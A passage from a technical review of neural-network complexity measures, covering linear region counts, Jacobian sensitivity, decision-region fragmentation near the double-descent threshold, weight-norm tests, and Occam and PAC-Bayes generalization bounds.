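Hanin and Rolnick showed that, with random starting weights, the average number of regions along any line through input space grows only in proportion to the number of units, at any depth. A unit adds a bend each time the value entering it crosses its threshold. It can add many bends only if that value crosses the threshold repeatedly, which requires either very steep slopes or closely coordinated weights. With random weights, a typical unit adds about one bend.

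To see whether training changes this, they counted regions in networks that reached 95 to 98 percent test accuracy on MNIST. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions started very close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training, and then rose again, but stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value. For a network with N units, the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N.

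In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase the number of regions. They trained a network with three layers of 32 units to memorize random labels for random points in a plane, a task for which extra regions should be useful. Before training, the network had about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, as their theory predicts. Training increased the number, and more memorization increased it further, but only by a small constant factor. The same architecture could have at least 34.7 million regions. When there was too much to memorize, training failed instead of producing more regions.

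These low counts apply to lines and planes. For a network with d inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume is

(TN)ᵈ/d! if N ≥ d, and 2ᴺ if N ≤ d,

where T is a constant that depends on the slopes and biases. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a network with 192 units falls under the second case. The bound is then no lower than the trivial limit of 2ᴺ on-off patterns. A trained network may therefore have an enormous number of regions in the full input space, even if a line through that space crosses only a couple of hundred.

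The number of regions can also depend on the task. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) developed *SplineCam*, which finds every region on a two-dimensional slice exactly. They trained two identical networks, six layers deep and 256 units wide, to compute the distance from any point in a picture to an outline. The network that learned the more intricate outline had far denser regions.

### Deviation from a straight line

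Counting bends gives each one the same weight. A score that rises from 0 to 1 along some path and then falls back to 0 has one bend. A score with 100 teeth of height 0.01 has 199 bends, but it is almost flat. Hanin and Rolnick proved that most neighbouring regions have different linear maps, but the difference can be negligible.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, therefore measured how far a network's scores depart from a straight line. They take two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and draw a straight line a(x) between the network's scores at these points. The absolute deviation is

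∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx

along the path from x₀ to x₁, calculated separately for each class. If the path has length 1, the single tall tooth has a deviation of 0.5 and the 100 tiny teeth have a deviation of 0.005.

They trained ResNet18s of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the labels corrupted, the setting in which double descent is clearest, and measured deviation along paths based on training images. The number of regions kept growing with width, but absolute deviation fell during the second descent, so the larger networks computed straighter functions despite having more pieces. Beyond the interpolation threshold, absolute deviation closely followed the test error. Deviation was also lower for networks trained with data augmentation and higher for networks that had to fit more wrong labels.

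Absolute deviation measures the height of the bends much better than their number. A score with 100 teeth of height 1 has a deviation of 0.5, the same as a score with one such tooth. Like the function norm, it doubles if we double all the network's scores. Gamba and colleagues intended it as a contrast to region counting, not as a new way to predict generalization.

### Sensitivity to the input

An earlier approach looks at slopes instead of bends. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, computed how strongly the predicted class probabilities respond to small changes in the image. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, with one row per class and one column per pixel. Its norm is

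‖J‖ = √(Σ (∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ)²),

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and xⱼ is the value of pixel j. Suppose that ‖J‖ = 2 at some image. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel then typically moves the probabilities by about 0.02. Novak and colleagues averaged the norm over test images, which requires no labels.

The choice of inputs matters because a function can be simple in one place and complicated in another. Novak and colleagues give the example of x³ sin(x), which looks more complicated than x but is practically zero between −0.01 and 0.01. To test whether networks behave this way, they measured sensitivity along ellipses in the space of MNIST images, some passing through three training images and others random. Both the Jacobian norm and the number of region boundaries per step were much lower near training images than far from them. A count over the whole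 input space would mostly cover places where no real image occurs.

They then compared thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, most of which had reached 100 percent training accuracy. The Jacobian norm correlated with the generalization gap across many widths, depths and training methods. Random labels and full-batch training (which uses the whole dataset at every step) raised the norm and worsened generalization, while data augmentation lowered it and improved generalization. The norm could also help predict which individual test images a network would get wrong. In one collection of 2,160 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the network that generalized best had the largest parameter count.

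However, the Jacobian norm partly reflects the network's confidence. With two classes and a margin of m, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the margin, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At m = 5, p(1 − p) is about 0.0066. Doubling all the scores doubles the slope of the margin but reduces p(1 − p) to about 0.000045, so the Jacobian norm falls about 73-fold even though the decision boundary doesn't move. Novak and colleagues report that the Jacobian of the raw scores, which doesn't have this problem, predicted test performance less well. The measure may therefore succeed partly because it reflects how confident a network is on new images, and not only how smooth its function is.

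### Smooth fits to wrong labels

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) tested whether large networks that fit wrong labels and still do well on new images do so by confining each wrong label to a narrow spike around its training image. They measured how steeply the loss changes as the input moves away from a training image, and how much that slope changes. To stay close to realistic images, they followed paths made of increasingly strong alterations of the original image.

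The sharpness of the loss followed double descent, both as networks grew and as training went on, with higher peaks around images with wrong labels. Networks just large enough to fit the data did so sharply for both correct and wrong labels. Large networks fitted both smoothly, and confidently predicted the wrong label over a large volume around each mislabelled image, rather than in the narrow spikes one would expect from polynomial regression.

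The calculation uses only training data, so its strong correlation with test error is informative. But Gamba and colleagues also produced networks whose functions were smoother without generalizing better. This is possible because a function can be smooth near an input and still give the wrong output for it.

### Conceptual capacity

Szymanski and colleagues' measure, conceptual capacity, compares the linear maps that a network uses at different training images. The calculation has four steps:

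1. At each of N training images, take the linear function that matches the network's scores and slopes there.
2. Use each linear function to classify all N images.
3. For every pair of linear functions, record the share of images that they put in the same class. This gives an N × N table of similarities.
4. Compute the table's eigenvalues, scale them to add up to 1, and calculate their entropy, −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ.

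If all the linear functions agree on every image, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the capacity is 0 bits. If half the images share one linear function, the other half share another, and the two functions agree on 80 percent of images, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the capacity is about 0.47 bits. If the two never agreed, the capacity would be 1 bit. Regions with almost the same linear map therefore add very little capacity, however many there are.

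Doubling all the scores leaves conceptual capacity unchanged, because the similarities depend only on which class each linear function predicts. This is an advantage over absolute deviation and the Jacobian norm.

Szymanski and colleagues trained the image networks VGG16 and ResNet101 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with true and with random labels. Conceptual capacity was lower with true labels in all four comparisons. They then trained both architectures on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus up to 5,000 images with random labels. Test error and conceptual capacity both rose with the number of random labels. The larger training sets alone might have caused this, so they repeated the experiment with the total fixed at 15,000 images. The relationship remained, though it was noisy for ResNet101.

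The measure did not reliably predict which of two different architectures would have the lower test error. ResNet101 had a lower capacity than VGG16 but a higher test error on both datasets. Szymanski and colleagues compare this problem to that of support vector machines with different kernels, whose margins aren't comparable either. The method is also slow and needs a lot of memory, so they usually worked with samples of a few thousand images.

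### Why trained functions are simple

Trained functions may be simple because most weight settings produce simple functions. This happens even with a single unit. Suppose the unit outputs 1 if wx + b > 0 and 0 otherwise, where x is 0 or 1, and w and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The unit can compute four functions: always 1, always 0, the input itself, and its opposite. The two constant functions each have a probability of 3/8, and the other two 1/8 each. The constant functions are more likely because b contributes to both outputs, so they tend to agree.

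Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found a much stronger preference in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If random weights chose among them evenly, a million draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact, simple functions appeared again and again. They proposed an upper limit of the form

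probability of f ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − c),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, based on how far one can compress its list of outputs, and a and c are constants.

Training doesn't draw weights at random, so this preference matters only if it survives training. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated the probability that random weights that fit the training data would produce a given function, then compared it with how often stochastic gradient descent finds that function. The two correlated strongly. They concluded that the architecture's preference is the main influence on which function training finds, and that settings such as the optimizer and batch size have a smaller effect.

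The strength of the preference for simple functions also matters. About 2ᴷ functions have descriptions of K bits, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets a similar share of the total probability. With a weaker preference, complicated functions get most of the probability because there are so many of them. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the preference by changing the spread of the random weights in networks with smooth tanh units. They found that success on structured data depends on a preference strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

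That experiment worked because larger weights make a tanh network's function more complicated. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found that ReLU networks with random weights compute simple functions regardless of width, depth and weight size. Part of the reason is that scaling up all the weights of a ReLU network without biases only scales its output, whereas in a tanh network it turns a gentle slope into a steep step. They concluded that a preference for simplicity comes from components such as ReLUs, residual connections and normalization layers, not from neural networks in general, and that other designs can favour complicated functions.

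This would help explain why parameter counts and weight norms are poor guides to the complexity of ReLU networks. But random networks almost never fit a real training set, and the few weight settings that do may be unusual. The architecture alone doesn't determine which of these settings training reaches. In experiments by Novak and colleagues, switching from small-batch to full-batch training made the function learned by the same architecture more sensitive. In their work on grokking, Liu and colleagues delayed generalization on MNIST by starting the same network from larger weights.

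Conceptual capacity also changes a great deal during training. In VGG16, it was relatively high at the random starting weights, dropped as soon as training began, rose as the network fitted more of its training labels, and fell again around the time the network generalized best. Szymanski and colleagues also found that deeper random networks had a higher capacity for a fixed total number of weights, whereas Teney and colleagues found no effect of depth in ReLU networks. The two groups measured complexity differently and on different inputs, so a random network that counts as simple in one study may not in the other.

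## Fragmented decision regions and the weight-norm explanation

A classifier's mistakes depend only on which class gets the highest score, not on how steep or bent the scores are. Researchers have therefore also counted decision regions, the connected areas of input space in which a network predicts the same class. A network's fragmentation is the number of these regions on a plane through three training images. Fragmentation peaks with test error in double descent experiments and helps predict the generalization gap. Researchers tested whether large weights explain the fragmentation peak in small image networks, and found little trace of the peak in the size of the weights.

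### Counting regions on a plane

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, introduced the measure. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose three training images, x₁, x₂ and x₃. They define a plane in the space of all images.
2. Find two perpendicular directions in that plane, u₁ from x₁ towards x₂, and u₂ at a right angle to it.
3. Lay a grid over a rectangle that contains the three images. Each grid point, x₁ + au₁ + bu₂, is itself an image, a weighted blend of the original three.
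4. Record the class that the network predicts at each grid point.
5. Count the connected regions. Starting from any cell, mark the neighbouring cells with the same class, then their neighbours, until there are none left. That is one region. Start again from an unmarked cell, and continue until every cell has a mark.

The network's fragmentation is the average count over many triplets of images.

Suppose the three images are all cats and the grid has 100 cells. The network labels 90 cells "cat" in one region that contains all three images, 6 cells "dog" in another region, and 4 cells "cat" in a third, separate region. These three regions give the plane a fragmentation of 3.

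Two variants measure area instead. Foreign-region coverage is the share of the plane in regions that contain none of the three images, here (6 + 4)/100 = 10 percent. Foreign-class coverage is the share of the plane predicted as a class that none of the three images has, here 6 percent. If the six "dog" cells were separated from one another, fragmentation would rise from 3 to 8, but neither coverage would change.

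All three measures depend only on the predicted labels, so rescaling layers, copying units, adding cancelling pairs or doubling all the scores doesn't change them. Each of these operations does change at least one of the norms or smoothness measures described earlier. Zhang and Louis recommend that complexity measures respect such invariances. But an inaccurate network can still have a low value. A network that labels every image "cat" has a fragmentation of 1, the lowest possible.

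Somepalli and colleagues chose planes through real images because the predicted class hardly changed on planes through images of random or shuffled pixels. A network called DenseNet, for example, labelled images of random pixels "bird". They also proved that if a network's output changes slowly enough with its input, the output must be nearly constant over almost all images of random pixels.

### The peak near the interpolation threshold

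Somepalli and colleagues repeated the double descent experiment of Nakkiran and colleagues. They trained ResNet18s of widths 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10, where 64 is the standard width, with clean labels and with 20 percent label noise. With noisy labels, test error had a minimum at width 4 and a peak at width 10. Fragmentation also peaked sharply at width 10, where the network had fitted most of the correct labels but not yet all the wrong ones. With clean labels, fragmentation had a small peak near width 7, even though test error showed no double descent.

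In one of their pictures, the network of width 4 classifies only one of the three images correctly. The network of width 10 gets all three right, but the plane around them is broken into many small patches. By width 20 the patches have mostly merged, and at width 64 the boundaries are smooth.

The patches also depended largely on the random initial weights. Somepalli and colleagues trained networks of the same width from different initial weights and measured the share of grid points at which the networks predicted the same class. Agreement was high for very narrow and very wide networks but dropped near the threshold.

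Fitting wrongly labelled images can't alone explain the extra regions, because wide networks fit those images too, with far fewer regions. Somepalli and colleagues also measured how far one can move from a training image in a random direction before the prediction changes. Beyond width 10 this distance grew, even around wrongly labelled images, while the test error fell. They concluded that most of the error at the peak comes from oscillations that the network doesn't need in order to fit its data. This agrees with the earlier finding that large networks fit wrong labels smoothly over a large volume.

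In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) confirmed the peak in a simpler architecture. Their networks had four convolutional layers with k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, where k was between 4 and 64, followed by a layer of 400 units. They trained one set on clean CIFAR-10 labels and another with 10 percent of the labels changed, using three random seeds for each. Networks with k above 9 fitted all the clean training data, and those with k above 11 fitted all the corrupted data.

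They measured fragmentation on the same 500 planes for every network, with 2,500 grid points per plane. The three images on each plane came from the same class, so a network that had learned the class well should show close to one region. Fragmentation closely followed the test error as k increased, with a clear second descent. It was higher for networks trained on corrupted labels.

### Hidden layers and training time

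Mouton and colleagues also measured fragmentation inside the networks. A hidden layer outputs a list of numbers for each image. Three such lists define a plane, just as three images do, and the remaining layers can classify every point on it. Fragmentation peaked near the interpolation threshold in all four convolutional layers, and it decreased gradually from the first layer to the last.

They take the gradual decrease as a sign that the causes of fragmentation are spread across the network's layers. This is reasonable, but the counts are not strictly comparable between layers because a hidden plane may include points that no actual image can produce.

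Fragmentation was tracked in networks with k = 4, 10 and 64 over 1,000 passes through the data. It was very low before training. After the first pass, it rose and fell with the error on validation images and distinguished networks trained on clean labels from those trained on corrupted labels, even though it was calculated using only training images.

### Ranking other networks

These networks differed mainly in width and label noise. For a harder test, Mouton and colleagues applied the three measures to the PGDL competition's eight collections of trained networks. The table gives the scores on the competition's scale, which goes up to 100. It also includes Natekar and Sharma's winning measure and the "constrained margin", which some of Mouton's group had proposed earlier. This margin is the distance from a training image to the decision boundary along directions in which the training images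 vary a lot.

| Task | Fragmentation | Foreign-region coverage | Foreign-class coverage | Constrained margin | Competition winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 39.49 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 13.09 | 26.16 | 27.64 | 51.98 | 32.05 |
| 4 | 15.92 | 29.31 | 29.49 | 21.44 | 31.79 |
| 5 | 31.23 | 23.41 | 22.61 | 4.93 | 15.92 |
| 6 | 37.14 | 40.32 | 40.10 | 30.83 | 43.99 |
| 7 | 2.53 | 16.45 | 16.45 | 13.26 | 12.59 |
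| 8 | 10.91 | 9.84 | 9.99 | 13.48 | 9.24 |
| 9 | 17.46 | 37.00 | 37.24 | 51.46 | 25.86 |
| Mean of test tasks (6 to 9) | 17.01 | 25.90 | 25.94 | 27.26 | 22.92 |

(There is no Task 3. Researchers may develop a measure on Tasks 1 to 5 but should evaluate it only once on the others.)

Foreign-class coverage came second on the test tasks, close behind the constrained margin. Each did better on four of the eight tasks, so the small difference in their means is weak evidence of which measure is better. Area evidently predicts the gap better than the number of regions. The two coverage measures scored almost identically on every task, which suggests that separate patches of the correct class add little information.

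Mouton and colleagues also calculated Kendall's coefficient, which accounts for direction. On the test tasks it averaged 0.54 for fragmentation and 0.66 for foreign-class coverage. If there were no ties, these averages mean that 23 and 17 percent of pairs, respectively, were in the wrong order. Measuring at the first or last hidden layer instead of the input gave much lower averages.

Both measures clearly failed at the input on Task 1, the public CIFAR-10 collection. Kendall's coefficient was −0.23 for fragmentation, so more fragmented networks tended to have smaller gaps, and 0.02 for foreign-class coverage. At the last hidden layer, the coefficients were 0.68 and 0.71. Mouton and colleagues have no explanation for this reversal. The last-layer results don't make up for the failure, because there was no reason in advance to use the last layer for this task and the input for the others.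 The competition winner also failed on Task 1, but the constrained margin scored well, so the decision boundary contains useful information about these networks.

### Later work on region counts

In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported much stronger correlations. They mostly counted regions along the straight line between two random training images. They tested each of nine architectures in 27 settings, combining three learning rates, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay. The correlation between the number of regions and the generalization gap was 0.94 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet. In ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10, the average margin and the distance of the weights from their starting values correlated only weakly with the gap.

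The region counts were small. Two random CIFAR-10 images belong to different classes 90 percent of the time, so a network that classifies both correctly needs at least 1.9 regions on average. The trained ResNet18s averaged about 3.3.

The high correlations may be due to the learning rate, which varied a hundredfold. Higher rates gave both fewer regions and smaller gaps, so the learning rate may have caused both, as in the batch-size example that Jiang and colleagues used to warn about such correlations. The PGDL score guards against this by comparing networks whose hyperparameters are known, which may partly explain why fragmentation looked less impressive there.

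Region counts also didn't track the gap over the course of training. Li and colleagues averaged both over all their ResNet18 settings:

| Passes through the data | Gap in percentage points | Average number of regions | Correlation across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 3.14 | −0.53 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 3.02 | −0.29 |
| 60 | 18.2 | 3.10 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 26.7 | 3.22 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 30.4 | 3.25 | 0.98 |
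| 200 | 31.6 | 3.26 | 0.98 |

Between passes 40 and 200, the gap more than quadrupled, while the number of regions rose by only 8 percent. Early in training, the networks with more regions had smaller gaps. A plausible reason is that some settings had not yet fitted the data, and a network that has learned little has few regions and a small gap because its training and test errors are both high. The measure seems to work for comparing networks that have all nearly fitted their training data.

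Data augmentation also changes the relationship between the number of regions and the generalization gap. Training on randomly cropped and flipped images reduced the number of regions, but it improved test accuracy by more than expected from this reduction. So two networks with the same number of regions can have quite different gaps if only one was trained on augmented data.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) applies a similar idea to test images. For a fully connected network trained on MNIST, it follows the straight path from a training image to a test image of the same class and records how far along the path the prediction stays the same. On paths where the prediction changed before the test image, it typically changed several times. This is partly true by definition, since a path that leaves the correct class and ends at a correctly classified image must cross the class boundary at least twice.

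### What a plane and a grid can miss

Regions that look separate on a plane may be connected outside it, just as a plane that cuts through both legs of an arch shows two patches of one object. The two "cat" regions in the example above may therefore belong to one large region. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Nguyen and colleagues that, under certain conditions, each class forms a single connected region in the full input space. Fragmentation therefore measures how intricately the boundary crosses the plane, not how many regions the network has.

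A slice's number of dimensions seems to matter little for ranking networks. When Li and colleagues counted regions on slices of two to five dimensions, the correlations with the generalization gap on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.84 and 0.99. Extending the line through two training images to seven times the distance between them raised the average count from 3.56 to 6.39 and lowered the correlation from 0.98 to 0.93. All these slices still pass through or near training images, and even a five-dimensional slice covers very little of CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional image space.

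One alternative is to estimate the size of the boundary in all dimensions at once. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses the fact that a thin layer of fixed thickness around a surface has a volume proportional to the surface's area. Computing this volume is feasible in high dimensions, whereas counting all the regions is not.

The grid can also distort the count. It misses a region that fits between grid points, and it can split a thin diagonal strip into cells that touch only at their corners. A strip of ten such cells counts as ten regions unless corner contact counts as a connection.

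Li and colleagues found that grid resolution hardly affected their average region counts. The average was 2.76 regions with a 10 by 10 grid and 2.78 with grids from 30 by 30 to 50 by 50. The number of sampled planes mattered more, with an average of 2.24 from 10 planes and 2.78 from 100. Mouton and colleagues used 500 planes with 2,500 points each, the same as a 50 by 50 grid, so both numbers look sufficient by this standard. But networks near the interpolation threshold have many more small regions than the networks Li and colleagues tested, so the same grid may be too coarse for them.

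### Testing the size of the weights

Large weights can make a network's scores change steeply with its input, which can make the scores cross each other more often within a given distance. In the linear models described earlier, fitting the last few examples near the interpolation threshold also requires large weights. Fragmentation might therefore be a side effect of a large weight norm.

Mouton and colleagues tested this on the networks from their double descent experiment. They calculated the Frobenius norm and the mean absolute weight of each layer and checked whether either changed near the width with the most fragmentation. They added the mean absolute weight because the Frobenius norm also depends on how many weights a layer has. For example, a layer of 100 weights of size 0.1 has a Frobenius norm of 1, while a layer of 10,000 weights of size 0.05 has a norm of 5, although its weights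 are half as large.

The Frobenius norm of every layer changed smoothly with width, even around the fragmentation peak, and so did the mean absolute weight of the fully connected layers. The only exception was the mean absolute weight of the two shallowest convolutional layers, which rose around the width where fragmentation peaked. This happened with both clean and corrupted labels, although the networks trained on clean labels were less fragmented. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these layers may be linked to fragmentation, but that the size of their weights alone doesn't explain it.

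They also measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This added nothing, because the weights had grown so much during training that the distance was almost the same as the norm.

### How far the result goes

The evidence counts against weight size as the only cause of fragmentation, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by the same positive number changes none of its predicted labels, so its fragmentation stays the same. A highly fragmented network can therefore have tiny weights.

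This argument applies to raw norms, however, not to norms divided by the margin. To see how a normalized norm could matter, take a straight path of length D on the plane. Suppose that the lead of the winning class over the runner-up changes by at most s per unit of distance. A region in the middle of the path where the lead reaches m must be at least 2m/s wide, because the lead has to climb from zero to m and fall back again. The path therefore has room for at most

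Ds/(2m)

such regions. With D = 20, s = 5 and m = 1, each region is at least 0.4 wide, so there are at most 50. Doubling all the scores doubles both s and m and leaves the limit unchanged. The product of the layers' spectral norms gives an upper limit on how fast the scores can change, so this product divided by the margin could limit the number of regions with a clear winner. It can't limit the number of regions where the lead is tiny.

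Mouton and colleagues looked at one layer at a time and didn't test products or margins. Small increases in several layers could combine into a large increase in the product. For example, if each of five layers stretches its input by 20 percent more, the product rises by a factor of 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5.

Two other studies did find a peak in the product of the spectral norms. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained very similar networks, also with four convolutional layers of k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels. The product rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold and then fell, much like the test error. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found the same in convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Explicit regularization could reduce the peak in both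 the loss and their estimates of steepness. In the two-layer networks of Wang and colleagues, however, the spectral complexity kept growing with width.

A peak in the product also doesn't show that the product measures the function well. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh's upper bound on steepness was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope they measured at training images. The product may follow the trend in steepness but be useless for estimating its size. In their width experiments, however, the measured slopes also peaked at the threshold.

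Gamba and colleagues also got a different result for the distance from the starting weights, which peaked near the interpolation threshold in all the layers of their convolutional networks. They divided this distance by the norm of the starting weights, whereas Mouton and colleagues used the raw distance, and this may account for much of the disagreement. The starting norm grows with the square root of the width under a common method of choosing starting weights, so it is four times as large at k = 64 as at k = 4. For example, if the starting norms at k = 4, 10 and 64 were 5, 7.9 and 20, and the relative distances were 2, 4 and 2, the raw distances would be 10, about 32 and 40, with no peak at k = 10. The same growth with width could hide a modest peak in the Frobenius norms.

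The studies also trained their networks differently. Gamba and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, while Mouton and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a decreasing one, so each result may hold only for its own kind of training. Mouton and colleagues also tested only one architecture and dataset, which doesn't show whether norms and fragmentation are linked in other architectures, such as transformers.

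### Sharpness and the shallow layers

Sharpness may also help explain fragmentation. Li and colleagues proved a connection between the two for networks with one hidden layer and one output, trained by gradient descent. Along a line segment, each hidden unit switches on or off at most once. If M units switch, the output has at most M + 1 straight pieces. Each piece can cross zero at most once, so there are at most M + 2 regions. Every unit that switches is active at exactly one end of the segment, so a network with few active units must have few regions along the segment.

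Li and colleagues then showed that many active units make the training loss sharp. They assumed that sharpness settles at a level inversely proportional to the learning rate, which researchers have often observed in practice. A higher learning rate then means lower sharpness, fewer active units and fewer regions. The average number of regions is at most of order

N/(r²η),

where N is the number of training examples, r is the smallest length of an input and η is the learning rate. The limit is loose. With 50,000 examples, r = 30 and η = 0.1, it is about 560, ignoring constants, compared with the three or so regions that Li and colleagues counted in deep networks.

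By itself, this doesn't explain why fragmentation peaks as networks get wider at a fixed learning rate. But Gamba and colleagues found that the average curvature of the loss also peaks near the interpolation threshold, and they proved an inequality that connects curvature with sensitivity to the input. The main step is short. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the values entering the first layer's units. The gradient with respect to the first layer's weights W₁ has size ‖δ‖·‖x‖, while the gradient with respect to the image x is W₁ᵀδ, which has size at most ‖W₁‖_σ·‖δ‖. Therefore

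slope with respect to the image ≤ (‖W₁‖_σ / ‖x‖) × slope with respect to the weights.

Near a minimum, low curvature keeps the loss's slope with respect to the weights small. So the loss can be steep with respect to the input image there only if the first layer's weights are large or the curvature is high.

This suggests a possible role for the shallow layers, where Mouton and colleagues saw the mean absolute weight rise. Larger weights there would loosen the limit near the threshold, and the difference between clean and corrupted labels could come from sharpness. This is a conjecture, because the inequality limits the slope of the loss, not the number of regions, and nobody in these studies changed a norm to measure the effect on fragmentation. Khanh and colleagues' grokking experiments suggest a way to test it. If researchers held the norms of the first two layers fixed during training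 and fragmentation still peaked, those norms could not be the cause.

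## Bounds from description length, and the limits of any bound

Fragmentation and the other measures of the learned function can help rank networks, but they don't guarantee anything about the error on new data. The strongest guarantees come from the length of a network's description. If a short computer file can reproduce a trained network, the network's true error is provably close to its training error, however many weights it has. Researchers have used this idea to get non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of weights. These bounds are still well above the actual errors, and there is a proof that no bound computed only from the training data and the trained network can be tight in every situation.

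### The Occam bound

Take a single function, chosen before anyone sees the training data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most

e^(−2nt²),

where n is the number of training examples. With n = 50,000 and t = 0.01, this is about 0.00005.

Like the VC bound, the Occam bound has to cover every function that training might choose, but it is tighter for functions with short descriptions instead of treating all functions alike. Suppose we fix a code in advance that gives each function its own binary string, with no string forming the start of another. If we accept a total probability δ that the bound fails, a function with a K-bit string gets a share equal to δ·2^(−K).

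These shares add up to at most δ. To see why, imagine recording repeated tosses of a fair coin as zeros and ones. The sequence begins with a particular K-bit string with probability 2^(−K), and it can begin with at most one string from the code, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.

Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ·2^(−K) and solving for t gives

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

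With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every function in the code at once, including the one that training produces.

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, consider a network with 1.6 million weights, about as many as the small Inception network in the random-label experiments. Storing it at 32 bits per weight takes 51.2 million bits, which makes the added term about 18.8 and the bound vacuous. With a 5,000-bit description, the added term is 0.19, so a network that fits all its training examples has a true error of at most 19 percent. The two calculations use the same architecture and differ only in the description of the learned model. The added term falls below 1 when the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), or less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

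We have to fix the code before seeing the data. Otherwise we could name the trained network "1" afterwards and claim a description of one bit. In practice, researchers fix a decompression program and use the size of the compressed file. Wilson points out that this makes the bound easy to compute, because we can train the network in any way, measure its training error, compress it and put the file size into the formula. The formula also includes a small term for marking where the file ends. For a file of C bits, this term adds 2 ln C to the main term, C ln 2. When C is 5,000, the main term is about 3,466 and the extra term is about 17.

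Unlike the VC bound, the Occam bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. Anyone with the training images can recover their labels by running a network that fits them all. Encoding 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits them will almost never have a much shorter description. The added term is then about 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for a network that has only memorized its training labels.

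### Distributions over weights

Many weights don't need precise values. The PAC-Bayes theorem, which McAllester published in 1999, takes advantage of this by replacing the single trained network with a probability distribution Q over weight settings. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Each prediction uses weights drawn at random from Q. The code becomes a "prior" P, a distribution fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

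average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)),

where both averages are over Q. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P. If Q always gives the same network, and P gives that network a probability of 2^(−K), the divergence is K ln 2, as in the Occam bound.

For a single weight, let P be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that training sets the weight to 1. If the network works only when this weight is accurate to about 0.1, Q needs a standard deviation of 0.1, and describing the weight takes 2.31 nats, or 3.3 bits. If an accuracy of 0.5 is enough, it takes 0.82 nats, or 1.2 bits. A weight that has no effect can keep its prior distribution, so it adds nothing to the description length. A network with low sharpness, whose training loss hardly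 changes when its weights do, can therefore have a short description even if it has many weights.

Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes in 2017 to get the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, they started from the trained weights of the six digit-classifying networks described earlier. They gave each weight its own mean and variance, then adjusted these to minimize the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

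The resulting bounds on test error were between 16.1 and 22.3 percent, while the randomized networks had actual test errors of about 3 percent. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.016 bits per weight. When the same architecture learned random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous. For the network with true labels, the square-root formula above would have given about 24 percent. Dziugaite and Roy got 16.1 percent by using a version of the theorem that is tighter, especially when training errors are small.

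### Compressing image networks

A network that tolerates noise in its weights should also tolerate compression. In 2018 Arora and colleagues used this idea to derive computable bounds. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) explains that they measured each layer's robustness to perturbations and related it to the network's description length.

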